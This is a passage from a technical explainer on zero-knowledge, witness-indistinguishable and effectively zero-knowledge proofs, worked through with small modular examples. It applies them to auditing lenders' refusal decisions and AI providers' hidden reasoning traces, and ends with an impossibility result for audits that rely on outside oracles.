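| Zero knowledge | Learn anything beyond the truth of the statement | Still protects it | May fail |
| Witness indistinguishability | Tell which witness the prover used | Promises nothing | Survives |
| Witness hiding | Obtain a complete witness | Still protects it | May fail |

### An "or" proof modulo 23

To work an example by hand, let each ground correspond to a secret exponent. Suppose that for every applicant, the debt register and the fraud register each publish a power of 2 modulo 23, and give the lender the exponent only if the applicant is on that register. For this applicant, the debt register has published y₁ = 8, which is 2³, and the fraud register y₂ = 13, which is 2⁷. A lender that knows either 3 or 7 has a valid ground. (In a real system, the lender could instead make a Pedersen commitment to the result of each check, since proving that such a commitment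 contains "yes" also means proving knowledge of a discrete logarithm.)

Claus Schnorr's protocol proves knowledge of a single exponent w, where y = gʷ. The prover picks a random number z, called a nonce, and sends a = gᶻ. The verifier replies with a random challenge c. The prover sends r = z + c·w, and the verifier checks that

gʳ = a·yᶜ.

Anyone who knows the challenge in advance can pass without the secret, by choosing r first and working backwards to a = gʳ/yᶜ. *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols* (Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, 1994) uses this trick to build a proof of "one or the other". The prover runs Schnorr's protocol for both numbers at once. The auditor sends one challenge, which the prover splits into two parts that add up to it. The prover can choose one part in advance and fake that half, but the auditor's challenge then fixes the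 other part, and the prover needs a real secret to answer it.

Suppose the lender knows only the debt exponent, 3. Exponents and challenges count modulo 11, as in the earlier examples.

1. For fraud, the lender invents the challenge 4 and the response 9. Working backwards, it gets a₂ = 2⁹/13⁴ = 6/18 = 8, since 8·18 = 144 leaves 6.
2. For debts, it picks the nonce 6 and computes a₁ = 2⁶ = 18. It sends (18, 8).
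3. The auditor sends the challenge 9.
4. The lender has already used 4, so the part for debts is 5, and the response is 6 + 5·3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. It sends the split (5, 4) and the responses (10, 9).

The auditor confirms that 5 + 4 = 9 and checks both equations:

2¹⁰ = 12, and 18·8⁵ = 18·16 = 288, which also leaves 12;

2⁹ = 6, and 8·13⁴ = 8·18 = 144, which also leaves 6.

A lender that knew only the fraud exponent, 7, could have produced exactly the same messages:

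| | Lender knows 3 (debts) | Lender knows 7 (fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented in advance | Fraud: challenge 4, response 9 | Debts: challenge 5, response 10 |
| Nonce | 6, so a₁ = 2⁶ = 18 | 3, so a₂ = 2³ = 8 |
| First message | (18, 8) | (18, 8) |
| Remaining part of the challenge 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Genuine response | 6 + 5·3 = 10 | 3 + 4·7 = 9 |

A matching transcript must also be equally likely with either secret, or it would give the auditor evidence about which one the lender knows. Counting shows that it is. Each lender randomly chooses a nonce, an invented challenge and an invented response, each from eleven values, which gives 1,331 combinations. For any given challenge from the auditor, there are also exactly 1,331 acceptable transcripts, because the first part of the split and the two responses can each take eleven values and together determine everything else. Different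 combinations lead to different transcripts, so every acceptable transcript has a probability of 1/1,331 whichever secret the lender knows.

A dishonest auditor also gains nothing by choosing its challenge after studying the first message. Whichever of the two secrets is used, all 121 possible first messages are equally likely, and after any of them all eleven splits are equally likely. The proof therefore perfectly hides which ground was used, even from an auditor with unlimited computing power.

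To see that the lender must know one of the exponents, imagine rewinding it to its first message and sending the challenge 10 instead of 9. The part for debts becomes 6, and the response 6 + 6·3 = 24, which is 2. From the two responses, an extractor computes

(2 − 10)/(6 − 5) = −8, which is 3 modulo 11.

Two different challenges can never have the same two parts, so at least one secret can always be extracted. A lender that knew neither exponent could pass only by guessing the challenge, which would succeed with probability 1/11 here and with negligible probability in a group of realistic size.

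This argument needs no unproven assumption, but the link between knowing an exponent and having a ground depends on the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. A lender that could compute them could find the fraud exponent for an applicant who was never on the register.

Cramer and colleagues extend the construction to prove knowledge of at least d out of n secrets without revealing which ones. This takes about n times as much communication as a proof for one secret, and the secrets may belong to different kinds of problem. Attema, Cramer and Fehr (2020), in *Compressing Proofs of k-Out-Of-n Partial Knowledge*, mention uses of the one-out-of-two case in electronic voting, confidential transactions and ring signatures. A ring signature shows that some member of a group signed a message without identifying which one.

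No one knows whether every NP statement has a proof that combines unconditional soundness with this degree of secrecy. Fortnow's argument against perfect zero knowledge does not apply here, because the simulator for a witness-indistinguishable protocol may take far too long for a verifier to run. Nassar and Ramachandran report a conjecture that the answer is no here too, but say there is no evidence for it.

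### Why the auditor cannot extract either secret

Feige and Shamir proved that if a statement has two independent witnesses, every witness-indistinguishable protocol for it is also witness hiding. To see why with the lender's numbers, suppose an auditor could extract an exponent from these exchanges. It could then find a logarithm it didn't know, such as that of 13. It would pick an exponent, say 3, compute 2³ = 8, and run the "or" proof for 8 and 13 in random order, playing the lender's part itself. Its extraction method would output one of the two exponents. The exchange looks the same whichever exponent is used to run the proof, so the output can't depend on which one the auditor already had, and about half the time it would be 7. An auditor who could extract secrets could therefore compute discrete logarithms, which is infeasible in a group of the size used in practice.

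In 1994 nobody had shown that Schnorr's protocol was guaranteed to be witness hiding when run for a single number. Running it for two numbers took twice the work but gave the prover that guarantee.

The argument requires the witnesses to be independent. Two reasoning traces that differ only by a comma are different witnesses, but anyone who extracted one would have practically all of the other.

### When only one ground applies

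Many refused applicants will have debts but no fraud flag, or the reverse. Whether witness indistinguishability protects them depends on how the lender writes the statement. Suppose the relation accepts the name of any ground that applies to the applicant. For someone who only has debts, the only valid witness is the word "debts". There is then no second witness to compare it with, so a lender could satisfy the definition by sending the auditor the word itself. Kuykendall and Zhandry, in *Towards Non-Interactive Witness Hiding*, call the guarantee "completely meaningless" in such cases. They add that even with several witnesses, it is generally unclear what the verifier may learn. For example, it might be able to extract a valid witness other than the prover's.

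The "or" proof modulo 23 avoids the problem because its witnesses are exponents. The number 13 is a power of 2 whether or not the lender has received the exponent from the fraud register. Two witnesses therefore exist for every applicant, although the lender may know only one. The proof hides which ground the lender relied on, even when only one applies. A zero-knowledge proof of the first relation would also hide this, since zero knowledge does not depend on how many witnesses there are.

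### What all the explanations have in common

A larger model usually has many explanations for one decision. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about a case that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs. For an applicant with all 20, any ten signs form a sufficient reason, so the refusal has 184,756 sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially even for decision trees of very limited depth.

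Witness indistinguishability hides only the differences between these explanations. Suppose the lender refuses people who have a low income and either debts or a fraud flag. An applicant with all three has two sufficient reasons, low income with debts and low income with a fraud flag. A protocol could reveal that the applicant's income was low and still be witness-indistinguishable, because it would reveal this whichever reason the prover used. The decision-tree paper calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every explanation. In the example with 20 signs, no sign is necessary, because each sign is missing from at least one sufficient reason.

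An auditor looking for discrimination instead needs to know whether a sensitive feature occurs in any of the explanations. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call such a feature relevant and show that for some families of models it is computationally hard to determine whether a feature is relevant. A witness-indistinguishable proof does not help the auditor answer this question. If an applicant's neighbourhood and debts are each a sufficient reason for refusal, the lender can use the debts as its witness and never mention the neighbourhood.

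This is a form of cherry-picking, which Hinns and colleagues define as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that would be preferable under an agreed criterion. Here the lender does not publish the explanation it picked, so the auditor has less evidence than in their tests.

### Many proofs at the same time

A lender may deal with hundreds of auditors at once, or run many rounds of a protocol in parallel to save time. Feige and Shamir proved that a witness-indistinguishable protocol remains witness indistinguishable in both cases.

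Suppose a lender gives an auditor 100 proofs at the same time, and the auditor can tell whether all of them are based on debts or all of them are based on fraud. We can get from the first case to the second by switching one proof at a time from debts to fraud. At least one of these 100 switches must account for a hundredth or more of the auditor's advantage over guessing. The situations before and after that switch differ in only one proof, and the auditor could have produced the other 99 itself, because the definition allows it to know the witnesses. It could therefore learn something about the ground used in a single proof, which contradicts the assumption that a single proof is witness-indistinguishable. The argument works for any feasible number of proofs, and also if they overlap in time without starting together.

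Zero knowledge can fail under the same conditions. Feige and Shamir constructed a protocol in which the prover has a secret exponent and the verifier first states whether it already knows the exponent. If the verifier says yes and proves it in zero knowledge, the prover sends the exponent. Otherwise, the prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the exponent. A single run is harmless because only a verifier that already knows the exponent can receive it. But an auditor can start two runs at the same time, say no in the first and yes in the second, and relay the messages between them. The prover's proof in the first run then serves as the auditor's proof in the second, and the prover sends the auditor the exponent.

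That protocol is artificial, but the squares protocol has a similar weakness. If the prover sends forty first messages together and receives forty coin tosses together, the simulator has to guess all forty tosses at once instead of one at a time, which would take about a trillion attempts. Rosen cites results from 2019 showing that, if a standard lattice problem is hard, no cleverer simulator can avoid this, so many parallel rounds are not zero-knowledge.

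The parallel version still protects the secret. Each round is zero-knowledge and so witness-indistinguishable, which makes all forty together witness-indistinguishable. The square roots of 29 modulo 35 are 8, 13, 22 and 27. If an auditor could extract a root from a prover that used 8, the result would be 13 or 22 half the time. Subtracting 8 from 13 gives 5, a factor of 35, and subtracting it from 22 gives 14, which shares the factor 7 with 35. Either difference reveals the factors of 35. If factoring the real modulus is infeasible, so is extracting a root.

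### Committing to the ground in advance

An auditor may want the lender to commit to its explanation when it makes the decision, so that the lender cannot look for a better one afterwards. The type of commitment affects how many witnesses remain.

If the commitment is perfectly binding, only one explanation can be a witness for the statement "the explanation in this commitment is acceptable", and witness indistinguishability gives that explanation no protection. A perfectly hiding commitment allows several. Let 1 stand for debts and 2 for fraud, and suppose the lender publishes the Pedersen commitment 16 from the earlier table. It opens to 1 with the random exponent 10 and to 2 with the exponent 3. If both grounds apply, both openings are valid witnesses. The lender knows only one of them, but the definition covers every witness that exists, so a witness-indistinguishable proof must hide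 which one the lender has.

The same applies to a hidden reasoning trace. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, every trace that satisfies the policy has its own opening, and the real trace is hidden among all of them, whereas a perfectly binding commitment leaves only one trace that can be the witness.

Rosen describes a protocol by Tatsuaki Okamoto that proves knowledge of an opening for this kind of commitment. If an auditor extracted one of the eleven openings of 16, it would differ from the lender's with probability 10/11, and the auditor could then compute the discrete logarithm of h. The protocol is therefore witness hiding as long as that logarithm is hard to find.

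However, perfect binding can help prove soundness. Kuykendall and Zhandry discuss a two-message protocol by Pass in which the prover sends a perfectly binding commitment to its witness along with a witness-indistinguishable proof. In the soundness argument, a hypothetical brute-force search opens the commitment and finds the witness. An auditor with enough computing power could actually run this search, so the witness is protected only computationally.

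### Explaining a finished proof with the other ground

Suppose a court orders the lender to hand over all the random numbers it used in the "or" proof. The nonce 6 and the invented values 4 and 9 would seem to show that it relied on debts. But a lender that also knows the fraud exponent, 7, can use the finished transcript to compute 9 − 4·7 = −19, which is 3 modulo 11, and claim that it used the nonce 3 and invented 5 and 10. These numbers produce exactly the same proof, so the court cannot tell which account is true.

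*Explainable Arguments*, by Hanzlik and Kluczniak, turns this into a general property. An argument is explainable if anyone with a valid witness can take a finished transcript and compute random choices that would have led an honest prover with that witness to produce it. (The term does not refer to explaining a model's decision.) The paper proves that any argument explainable against dishonest verifiers is also witness-indistinguishable. Explainability is the stronger property. If the lender's first message also included a salted hash of its ground, the auditor might still be unable to tell the grounds apart, but nobody could find a salt that made the same hash fit the other ground, so the argument would not be explainable.

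A prover may also want to leave evidence of which ground it used. In the "or" proof, the lender could choose as its nonce the hash of a sentence such as "I relied on debts, file 4071", and reveal the sentence later. Someone with the fraud exponent could calculate another nonce, but not a sentence that hashes to it. To prevent provers from leaving such evidence, Hanzlik and Kluczniak require that a prover cannot feasibly find two different answers that the verifier would accept.

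Their protocol achieves this with witness encryption, which encrypts a message to a statement instead of a key, so that anyone with a valid witness can decrypt it:

1. The auditor picks a random string and encrypts it to the statement "this applicant has debts or is on the fraud register".
2. The lender decrypts it with whichever witness it has and returns the string.
3. The auditor checks that the string is the right one.

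Decrypting with either witness gives the same string, so the lender's answer doesn't reveal which one it used. If neither ground applies, no witness exists and the string stays hidden. The auditor also has to prove that it encrypted the string properly, because otherwise it could try to build a ciphertext that decrypts differently with each witness.

For years this was only theoretical, because no practical witness encryption existed for general statements. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups*, constructed a scheme for all NP statements and proved it secure in an idealised model of the group. An OpenAI model found the main results, following a general strategy that Hair and Sahai had suggested. Two months later, Tse, Vanjani and Vesely (2026), in *Praxis*, shrank the ciphertext by more than ten orders of magnitude, to 7.88 gibibytes for any NP statement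 at 100-bit security. Encryption takes seconds on a laptop, and so does decryption once the lender has a proof in Groth16, a common type of zkSNARK.

An explainable audit is therefore possible, but the auditor would have to send almost eight gibibytes for every question, whereas an ExpProof proof is under 20 kilobytes. Proving that such a large ciphertext is well formed would probably also take the auditor a lot of computation. Soundness would also depend on the Groth16 setup, since anyone who kept its secret randomness could decrypt every ciphertext and answer without a valid ground.

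An auditor of a lender has little reason to want this property. Hanzlik and Kluczniak designed it for people under pressure, such as a whistleblower whose computer a government might seize, or a voter whose employer demands evidence of how they voted. These provers are the weaker party, and being able to deny an account protects them. In an audit, the prover is usually a company, and the auditor may later want to hold it to a particular ground. An explainable argument would let the company avoid this by truthfully saying that the proof is consistent with either ground. Such an argument would suit an employee of an AI developer who wanted to prove that they worked on a model without being identifiable, even after a search of their laptop.

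An ordinary "or" proof partly shares this drawback. Cramer and colleagues note that nobody can later "open" the proof to find out who was involved, as other kinds of group signature allow. An auditor who wants that option can ask the lender for a separate commitment to its ground for the decision, and a court could order the lender to open that commitment.

### Whether the model used the ground

These proofs show that the lender holds a valid ground, but not that its model relied on that ground. A model might refuse applicants because of where they live. The lender could then search its records for those applicants' debts and, whenever it found some, give a valid proof that the applicant had debts or a fraud flag.

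Under US credit law, a lender could not explain a refusal by giving a ground that applied to the applicant but played no part in the decision. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, states in its official interpretation of the rules for refusing credit that the reasons given must describe "the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must also tell the applicant its principal reasons, so a proof that conceals them could satisfy an outside auditor but could not replace the notice to the applicant.

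To prevent the lender from searching for an excuse after the fact, the relation has to connect the ground to the decision. It should first check, as in ExpProof, that the decision came from a model the lender committed to in advance. This check does not settle what it means for the model to have used a ground.

When a model consists of explicit rules, its execution determines which ground produced the decision. Suppose a program refuses any applicant with debts and checks the fraud register only for applicants without them. If an applicant has debts and is also on the register, the program stops at the debt check and never consults the register. The relation can include the step at which the program stopped and accept only the ground checked at that step.

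A neural network combines all the features at once, so no step can be attributed to a single ground. One way to test whether a ground mattered is to remove it, run the committed model again and see whether the decision changes. This works badly when two grounds are each sufficient. If only the applicant's debts or only the fraud flag were removed, the model would still refuse the application, so by this test neither ground mattered.

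A better test for these cases is whether the ground is a sufficient reason for the committed model, that is, whether the model would refuse every applicant with the same debts, whatever their other features. The lender could not establish this by searching its records, because it is a fact about the model. A certifier such as Azkaban or PANDA could try to prove it, but every feature except debts could take any value. This range of inputs is much wider than for local robustness, so the certifier might often fail to reach a result.

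One sufficient reason for a decision does not rule out another. A model that would refuse this applicant for their debts alone might also refuse them for their neighbourhood alone. To rule that out, an auditor needs to also check that the neighbourhood is not relevant in the sense of Huang, Cooper and colleagues. The simplest way to guarantee this is to prove that the committed model does not take the neighbourhood as an input, though other features may still act as substitutes for it.

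Each condition added to the relation reduces the number of valid witnesses. Once the relation accepts only the ground at which the program stopped, there is exactly one witness for a given program and applicant. If the lender's commitment to its program is perfectly binding, witness indistinguishability no longer protects the ground, and the lender needs a zero-knowledge proof. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, the same public value could also be a commitment to a program that checks the fraud register first. A second witness therefore exists, and a witness-indistinguishable proof has to hide which one the lender has. The lender cannot use the second program to lie, because the commitment is still computationally binding.

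## Perfect soundness without interaction: effectively zero-knowledge proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anyone can check at any time, and no false statement has a valid one. The lender's "or" proof does not meet this standard because an auditor must send a challenge, which a cheating lender may guess. A zkSNARK is a single message, but its soundness is only computational. In 1994, Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that an ordinary proof cannot be zero-knowledge, except for problems that are easy to solve. Ilango, in *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025), found a weaker definition of secrecy that ordinary proofs can meet.

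### What a simulator could be used for

Suppose a proof system used one message and no setup, had perfect soundness, and also had a simulator. Take a large network that may or may not have a valid three-colouring. Anyone could run the simulator on it and check the output as a verifier would:

- If a colouring exists, the output looks like a genuine proof, so the check succeeds. (If it failed, the check itself would be a quick way to tell simulated proofs from genuine ones.)
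- If no colouring exists, the check fails, because no acceptable proof exists.

The simulator would therefore give a fast way to decide whether any network has a three-colouring, and with it every other problem in NP.

Computational soundness alone doesn't remove the difficulty, because a cheat could run any simulator that produced acceptable proofs of false statements. The squares protocol avoids this because its simulator guesses the coin before choosing the first message, which a cheat facing a live verifier cannot do. In systems with a trusted setup or a random oracle, the simulator similarly chooses the setup string or the oracle's answers.

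Interaction cannot be combined with perfect soundness either. If every false statement fails regardless of the verifier's coin tosses, the verifier can announce in advance that every toss is heads without losing soundness. The prover then knows all the challenges and can send all its responses in one message, so the same argument applies.

### Witness-indistinguishable proofs in one message

Witness indistinguishability does not require an efficient simulator, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. A non-interactive witness-indistinguishable proof, or NIWI, consists of a single message, needs no setup and has perfect soundness. The verifier cannot tell which valid witness the prover used.

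There are several ways to build NIWIs. Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai use bilinear groups, which resemble the groups behind Pedersen commitments but have an extra operation for multiplying hidden exponents. The prover generates its own setup string, which can be of a type that makes false proofs impossible or a type that makes them possible. Nobody can feasibly tell the two types apart, so the prover has to prove the statement under two strings that differ by a fixed amount, which guarantees that at most one allows forgery. Soundness therefore needs no unproven assumption, although secrecy does.

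A NIWI may protect nothing if the statement has only one witness. Kuykendall and Zhandry studied the remedy of proving "x or y" instead of x, where y is false. If y were true, anyone with a witness for y could produce convincing proofs without a witness for x. An attack that extracts witnesses for x is therefore evidence that y is false. If such attacks worked for every false y, every false statement would have a short certificate that it is false, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. So a suitable y should exist, but Kuykendall and Zhandry had no procedure for finding one.

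### An alternative that nobody can feasibly refute

Ilango takes the false alternative from mathematical logic. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for mathematics, and ZFC+ adds the axiom that ZFC is consistent. In Ilango's concrete candidate, the provider gives a NIWI proof of this statement:

the claim is true, or ZFC+ has a proof of a contradiction of length at most λ.

The number λ sets the level of security. A witness for the second part would be a contradiction in ZFC+. If ZFC+ is consistent, no such witness exists, so a valid proof establishes the claim.

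Yet showing that no such contradiction exists seems to take an enormously long proof. Checking every possible text of 1,000 bits, for example, would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Ilango conjectures that every ZFC proof of this fact has a length exponential in some power of λ. The alternative refers to ZFC+ because Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that ZFC has fairly short proofs that ZFC itself contains no short contradiction. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) describes the alternative in terms of the standard axioms instead.

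Suppose an AI provider uses this method to prove that a hidden reasoning trace satisfies a policy, and an auditor has a program that recovers the trace from the proof. The program would lead to an impossible result:

1. The auditor can test the program on traces whose contents are known. A record of the tests is a short mathematical proof that the program works.
2. If ZFC+ had a short contradiction, anyone holding it could produce proofs without knowing any trace. By witness indistinguishability, these would look genuine, so a simulator would exist.
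3. If a simulator existed, the program could recover traces from simulated proofs, and so from public information alone. But this is infeasible by assumption.
4. The program's success is therefore a short proof that ZFC+ has no short contradiction. If no short proof of this exists, neither does the program.

The contradiction does not exist, so the real statement may have only one witness, but the argument uses witness indistinguishability only in the imagined case of step 2. The alternative must also be hard to refute for someone who may assume, as extra axioms, that the NIWI is secure and that the trace is hard to find.

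Quanta Magazine compares the construction to a lock whose maker admits it is insecure but promises that nobody can prove this. Opening the lock would prove it insecure, so if the promise holds, the lock is safe.

Ilango calls a prover effectively zero-knowledge to a logical system if the system has no proof of feasible length that the prover lacks a simulator. The prover does in fact lack one, but it can still have any falsifiable security property that follows from having a simulator. A property is falsifiable if a test, which cryptographers call a game, can establish whether a given attack succeeds. For encryption, the game encrypts one of two messages at random, many times, and counts how often the attacker identifies the right one. For each falsifiable property of zero knowledge, Ilango's theorem provides a one-message prover that has the property and perfect soundness.

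### Two assumptions, and why both are needed

The construction assumes that NIWIs exist and that no optimal proof system exists. A proof system is any fast procedure for checking proofs that never accepts a proof of a false statement. It is optimal if its shortest proof that a formula has no solution is always at most polynomially longer than the shortest in any other system. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that there is no such system. Under a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, for any proof system, some fast program generates formulas that have no solution, but the system has no short proofs of this. Ilango's general theorem uses these formulas as the false alternative.

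(To obtain the falsifiable properties, Ilango also assumes that P = BPP, meaning that fast randomised computations have fast deterministic equivalents. An attack may succeed only some of the time, and step 1 needs a short proof of how often.)

Both main assumptions are necessary for the result about falsifiable properties. NIWIs are necessary because witness indistinguishability is itself a falsifiable property of zero knowledge, and a one-message, perfectly sound prover with that property is a NIWI.

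The other case uses a game about commitments. Suppose an optimal proof system existed. For any perfectly sound verifier, it would have short proofs that the verifier accepts no false statement up to a given length. An auditor who received a proof that a commitment contains 1 could attach one of these soundness proofs, and the two together would prove, in a fixed public system, that the commitment contains 1.

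If the provider had a simulator, the auditor could not do this. Otherwise the auditor could use simulated proofs to tell commitments to 1 from commitments to 0, which the commitment's hiding property rules out. So "the auditor cannot produce such a proof" is a falsifiable property of zero knowledge, and no perfectly sound prover would have it. This argument also relies on the standard assumption that perfectly binding commitments exist. Ilango adds that the conjecture about optimal systems may not be needed if one wants only the "natural" security properties that cryptographers already use.

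### Who bears the risk in an audit

zkLLMPoT hides the weights perfectly, but a provider that could compute discrete logarithms could prove false claims. With an effectively zero-knowledge proof, the risks are the other way round. A broken assumption could expose the secret but could never make a false claim pass, provided that the NIWI's soundness is unconditional, as in the bilinear version, and that the added alternative really is false.

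A quantum computer that broke the bilinear groups could recover secrets from every proof an auditor had kept. But a court could still rely on an old proof, even if it didn't know when the provider made it. Such proofs suit cases where the evidence has to last for decades but the secrets will soon lose their value.

The advantage also depends on the commitment. With a perfectly hiding commitment, an opening to a compliant model always exists, so perfect soundness would guarantee nothing. The provider therefore needs a perfectly binding commitment, which has to be about as long as the secret because different secrets must have different commitments. That would be over 200 gigabytes for Llama 4 Maverick, but only about 5.6 kilobytes for a reasoning trace of 2,624 tokens at 17 bits each.

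*A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs* (Krajíček, 2026) points out that the verifier has to take the soundness of the method on trust, because the logical system that represents the verifier has no short proofs that the added alternatives are false. If the verifier adds this soundness to the system as an axiom, the prover is no longer zero-knowledge relative to the enlarged system. This matters less in practice, because whether an attack program works does not depend on what the auditor believes. Every falsifiable property that Ilango's argument establishes with the original axioms therefore still holds.

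### A privacy goal it covers, and one it does not

Witness hiding is falsifiable, because a test can check whether the auditor's output is a valid witness. A provider could therefore prove a claim about a reasoning trace in one message without letting the auditor recover the whole trace, as long as the trace was hard to find beforehand. Ilango gives the first non-interactive witness-hiding proofs in which ordinary programs can generate everything the two parties need. The choice of false alternative may depend on how the secrets are distributed, and Ilango conjectures that no single prover hides witnesses for every hard distribution.

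With this construction, an auditor can pass the proof on to others. Unlike the reporter's tape of the cave, a one-message proof convinces everyone who receives a copy. A provider that wanted to satisfy a regulator without giving competitors or litigants the same evidence would need a live exchange.

This limitation does not contradict the theorem. Ilango shows that every perfectly sound prover lacks at least one falsifiable property, which is that a recipient cannot produce a proof that the prover's own verifier accepts. Deriving that property from a simulator requires knowing that the verifier is sound, which the logical system cannot feasibly prove. Fiat–Shamir proofs can also be passed on, so a provider that already uses zkSNARKs would lose nothing in this respect. Amit Sahai, a cryptographer at UCLA, told Quanta Magazine that it is hard to think of a real situation where effective zero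 knowledge would not be good enough.

### Distance from practical use

Nobody seems to have built an audit system of this kind. Ilango's main theorem shows that a suitable prover exists for each logical system without giving a way to construct it, and the security of the ZFC+ version is a conjecture. Krajíček notes that researchers have proposed several ways to generate the hard formulas but have not proved that any of them works, even assuming that such formulas exist.

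The proofs would also be long, because in the bilinear version they grow with the number of operations in the circuit. Maverick performs about 16 billion multiplications per token, so even at 32 bytes for each, a proof for one token would be about 500 gigabytes, compared with 18.78 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. A simple policy check on a committed trace would be far more realistic.

Ilango suggests that an unsolved problem in arithmetic might give a more efficient false alternative. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it, add 1 and halve the result. Starting from 7, this gives

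11, 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5, 8, 4, 2, 1,

which reaches 1 after 11 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number reaches 1, and evidence suggests that a number n needs at most about 42·ln n steps. The alternative could be "some 128-bit number needs more than 100·ln n steps", which a circuit can check for a given number in fewer than 9,000 steps of simple arithmetic. Any attack on the provider's secret would then amount to a proof, given the cryptographic assumptions, that no such number exists.

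This protection would last only until someone found a proof by other means. AI tools have already helped settle the old question about Reed–Solomon codes, so a provider could not count on the protection lasting many years. A published proof would remove the guarantee but would not necessarily give anyone an attack.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Krajíček shows that, under a further conjecture about hard formulas, the same idea can give ordinary zero knowledge if the two parties share a random string. Part of the string defines a function with relatively few outputs, and the rest is a random candidate. The false alternative is the claim that the candidate is one of the function's outputs. If the function turns 108-bit inputs into 200-bit outputs, this claim is true by accident with probability at most 2⁻⁹². Soundness is therefore no longer perfect, and both parties must trust the source of the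 string.

Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, use unprovability to protect the verifier instead. They study a system of short, one-message arguments whose designers had proved soundness only for false statements with a short refutation in the logical system Extended Frege. A successful forgery would therefore certify that a statement has no such refutation. Hsieh and colleagues assume that a certain weak theory cannot prove any such method of certification correct, and show that the arguments are then sound for all of NP. The result also needs standard cryptographic assumptions and a trusted setup string. Soundness is computational, so a failed assumption here could let a false claim pass.

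Ilango is now looking at other impossibility results in cryptography. According to IAS's *A Cryptography Breakthrough Rooted in Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* (2026), one area of interest is secure multi-party computation, which could let a company train a model on patient data without seeing the records.

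## Audits that depend on outside judgement: an impossibility result and signed answers

Every relation so far has been a calculation that a circuit can carry out, such as running a network or counting its errors. Some audits need an answer that no circuit can compute, because it comes from a person, an experiment or an outside database. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can keep the secret in such audits. They also showed that this impossibility no longer holds if the outside source signs its answers.

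They give two examples. In the first, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know whether the assessment is right. Checking it against the records requires a physician, but the employee should not have to hand the records over. In the second, a company offers a partner a drug molecule that an AI system designed. The partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties, which requires a laboratory test. To run the test independently, the partner would need a physical sample, from which it could work out the secret structure.

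### Checks that consult an oracle

Complexity theorists model the outside source as an oracle, a function f that people can query but cannot look inside. The prover's claim becomes

there is a w such that Dᶠ(x, w) = 1.

Here D is the public checking procedure, and the superscript f means that D can query the oracle f. The witness w is the medical records or the structure of the molecule. The statement x is the published conclusion and an identifier for the employee or the molecule. Both the prover and the verifier can query f.

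The usual proof systems cannot handle this claim. General-purpose zero-knowledge proofs need the code of the relation, as Liang and Pandey note in *Towards a Unified Approach to Black-Box Constructions of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. They cite Rosulek's result, in *Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?*, that the code is needed even for claims as simple as "this number is a possible output of f", where f is a one-way function. A circuit can contain the code of a hash function, or of a classifier that labels reasoning traces, but nobody has code that computes a physician's judgement.

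Earlier work on such claims was about checking them quickly. Researchers on scalable oversight want a person or a cheap model to check an AI system's work without redoing it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that this is impossible in general. If a computation makes t queries to a random oracle, the verifier cannot check it with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. An employer might accept a slow check if it protected the records, so Chiesa and colleagues let the verifier take polynomially longer than the computation itself and ask only whether the witness can stay hidden.

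### A table with one hidden row

The impossibility proof uses a computation from Barbara and colleagues. The oracle holds a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, and each row has a different m-bit string as its label. Anyone may ask the oracle for an entry by naming its row and column. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the witness is that row's label. In a simplified version of the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed.

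A given row is all zeros with probability 1/2ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ rows, a table has one such row on average, and it has none with probability

(1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ),

which is about 0.37 for all but the smallest tables.

For m = 20, the table has 1,048,576 rows. Someone who knows the right label can confirm it with 20 questions, but someone who tests 1,000 rows without knowing it will find an all-zero row only about 0.1 per cent of the time. An auditor could still read all of the table's roughly 21 million entries, but reading the whole table would be impossible with m = 128.

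### Two worlds

Suppose there were a protocol for this claim that was complete and sound. A cheating prover without a witness could try the following trick. It picks a row label at random and runs the honest prover's program with that label as the witness. Whenever the program asks the oracle about the chosen row, the cheat replaces the answer with a zero. With m = 2 and the label 10, the two tables might look like this:

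| Row | Real table | What the program is told |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 01 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| 10 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| 11 | 0 1 | 0 1 |

The real table has no all-zero row, so the claim is false and the verifier must reject it. In a second world, the right-hand table is the real one. The label 10 is then a genuine witness and the prover is honest, so the verifier must accept.

The two tables differ only in row 10. A verifier that never queries this row gets the same answers from the oracle in both worlds. It also gets the same messages from the prover, which runs the same program on the same information. It would therefore reach the same decision in both worlds, which would be wrong in one of them. To be right in both, the verifier has to query row 10. But it can only query a row by naming it, so it must have learned the witness from the prover.

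If the cheat overwrites a random row with zeros in a random table that has no all-zero row, the result has exactly the same distribution as a random table that happens to have one all-zero row. The second world is therefore not a special case, and the argument applies to ordinary honest exchanges.

Let α be the probability that the verifier rejects an honest prover, and β the probability that it accepts this cheat. Let ε be the probability that the table has exactly one all-zero row and the verifier can recover its label after the exchange. Chiesa and colleagues prove that for large tables

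α + β + ε > 0.36.

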